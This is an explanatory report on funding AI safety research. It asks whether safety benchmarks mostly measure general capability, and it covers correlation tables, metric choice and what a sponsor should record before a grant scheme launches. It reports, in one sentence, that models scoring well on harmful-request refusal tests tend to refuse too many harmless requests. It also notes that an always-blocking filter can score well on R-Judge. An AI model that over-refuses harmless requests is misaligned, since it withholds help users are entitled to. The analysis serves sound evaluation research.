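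A company may prefer to judge safety research by a benchmark, a standard test that gives each AI model a score. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether such scores measure anything separate from general capability. They gave 26 chat models ordinary tests in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and combined the results into one capability score, using the weighted average that captured the most variation between models (the first principal component). They then compared how each safety benchmark ranked the models with how the capability score ranked them. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, zero means they have no consistent relationship, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

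| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get past its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
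| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three benchmarks behaved much like additional capability tests. About half of all the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could improve its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the improvement as safety research. Ren and colleagues also point out that researchers applying for grants have a reason to describe capability work as safety work, which is a problem for any company that funds them.

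The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20%. The Brier score can still help compare two calibration methods on the same model. Sponsors can use the same kind of comparison in other research by asking grantees to test one model with and without their method and report its capability scores both times.

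Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks on the same subject often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Scores on tests of refusing harmful requests were clearly distinct from capability, but models that did well on these tests tended to refuse too many harmless requests. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between tests does not make a test bad, since "bias" or "safety" may cover several different things.

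A poor metric can also reward a useless defence. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell if records of AI agents' behaviour are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every one and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, so a prize based on this score could go to a filter that blocks everything.

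The same study shows how small samples can mislead. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on a test of refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was only 0.02.

### When safety and capability improve together

A safety improvement can be real even when safety scores correlate strongly with capability. A more capable medical chatbot may give fewer dangerous answers simply because it knows more medicine, and its patients are still safer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a shift away from judging safety by refusal alone. Some researchers now also expect a safe answer to be helpful, for instance by explaining why the model can't do what the user asked. By that definition, safety and capability should partly overlap.

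Safety can also fall as capability rises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which people might judge less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 because GPT-5 could help design weapons.

Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve as models grow. Their companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, advises researchers to focus on problems that larger models won't solve. This is an argument about additionality, because if a problem will go away with the next model anyway, paying someone to fix it does little except get it fixed sooner.

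A correlation between safety scores and capability is a good reason to ask whether safety work needs a reward, but it can't settle the question. The developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, so scores could rise with capability because of safety work that somebody had to invent and pay for. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both safer and more useful, and a sponsor that rejected every method with commercial value would have rejected it. A sponsor can find out whether a method works by testing it on a fixed model, and whether its money is needed by checking who else would pay for the method.

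### What to record before launch

Much of this evidence is cheap to collect at the start and hard to reconstruct later. Before a scheme opens, the company should record or arrange to record:

- the main outcome, the date on which someone will measure it, and who that will be
- every applicant's score, including those it rejects, and how it set the funding line
- each applicant's recent output, current plans and other applications for money
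- permission to contact unsuccessful applicants later
- repair times or other starting figures for projects outside the scheme as well as those in it
- its definition of safety work, with examples of work that doesn't qualify
- the exact model and capability tests that grantees will use to evaluate a new method
- the result that would lead it to change or close the scheme.
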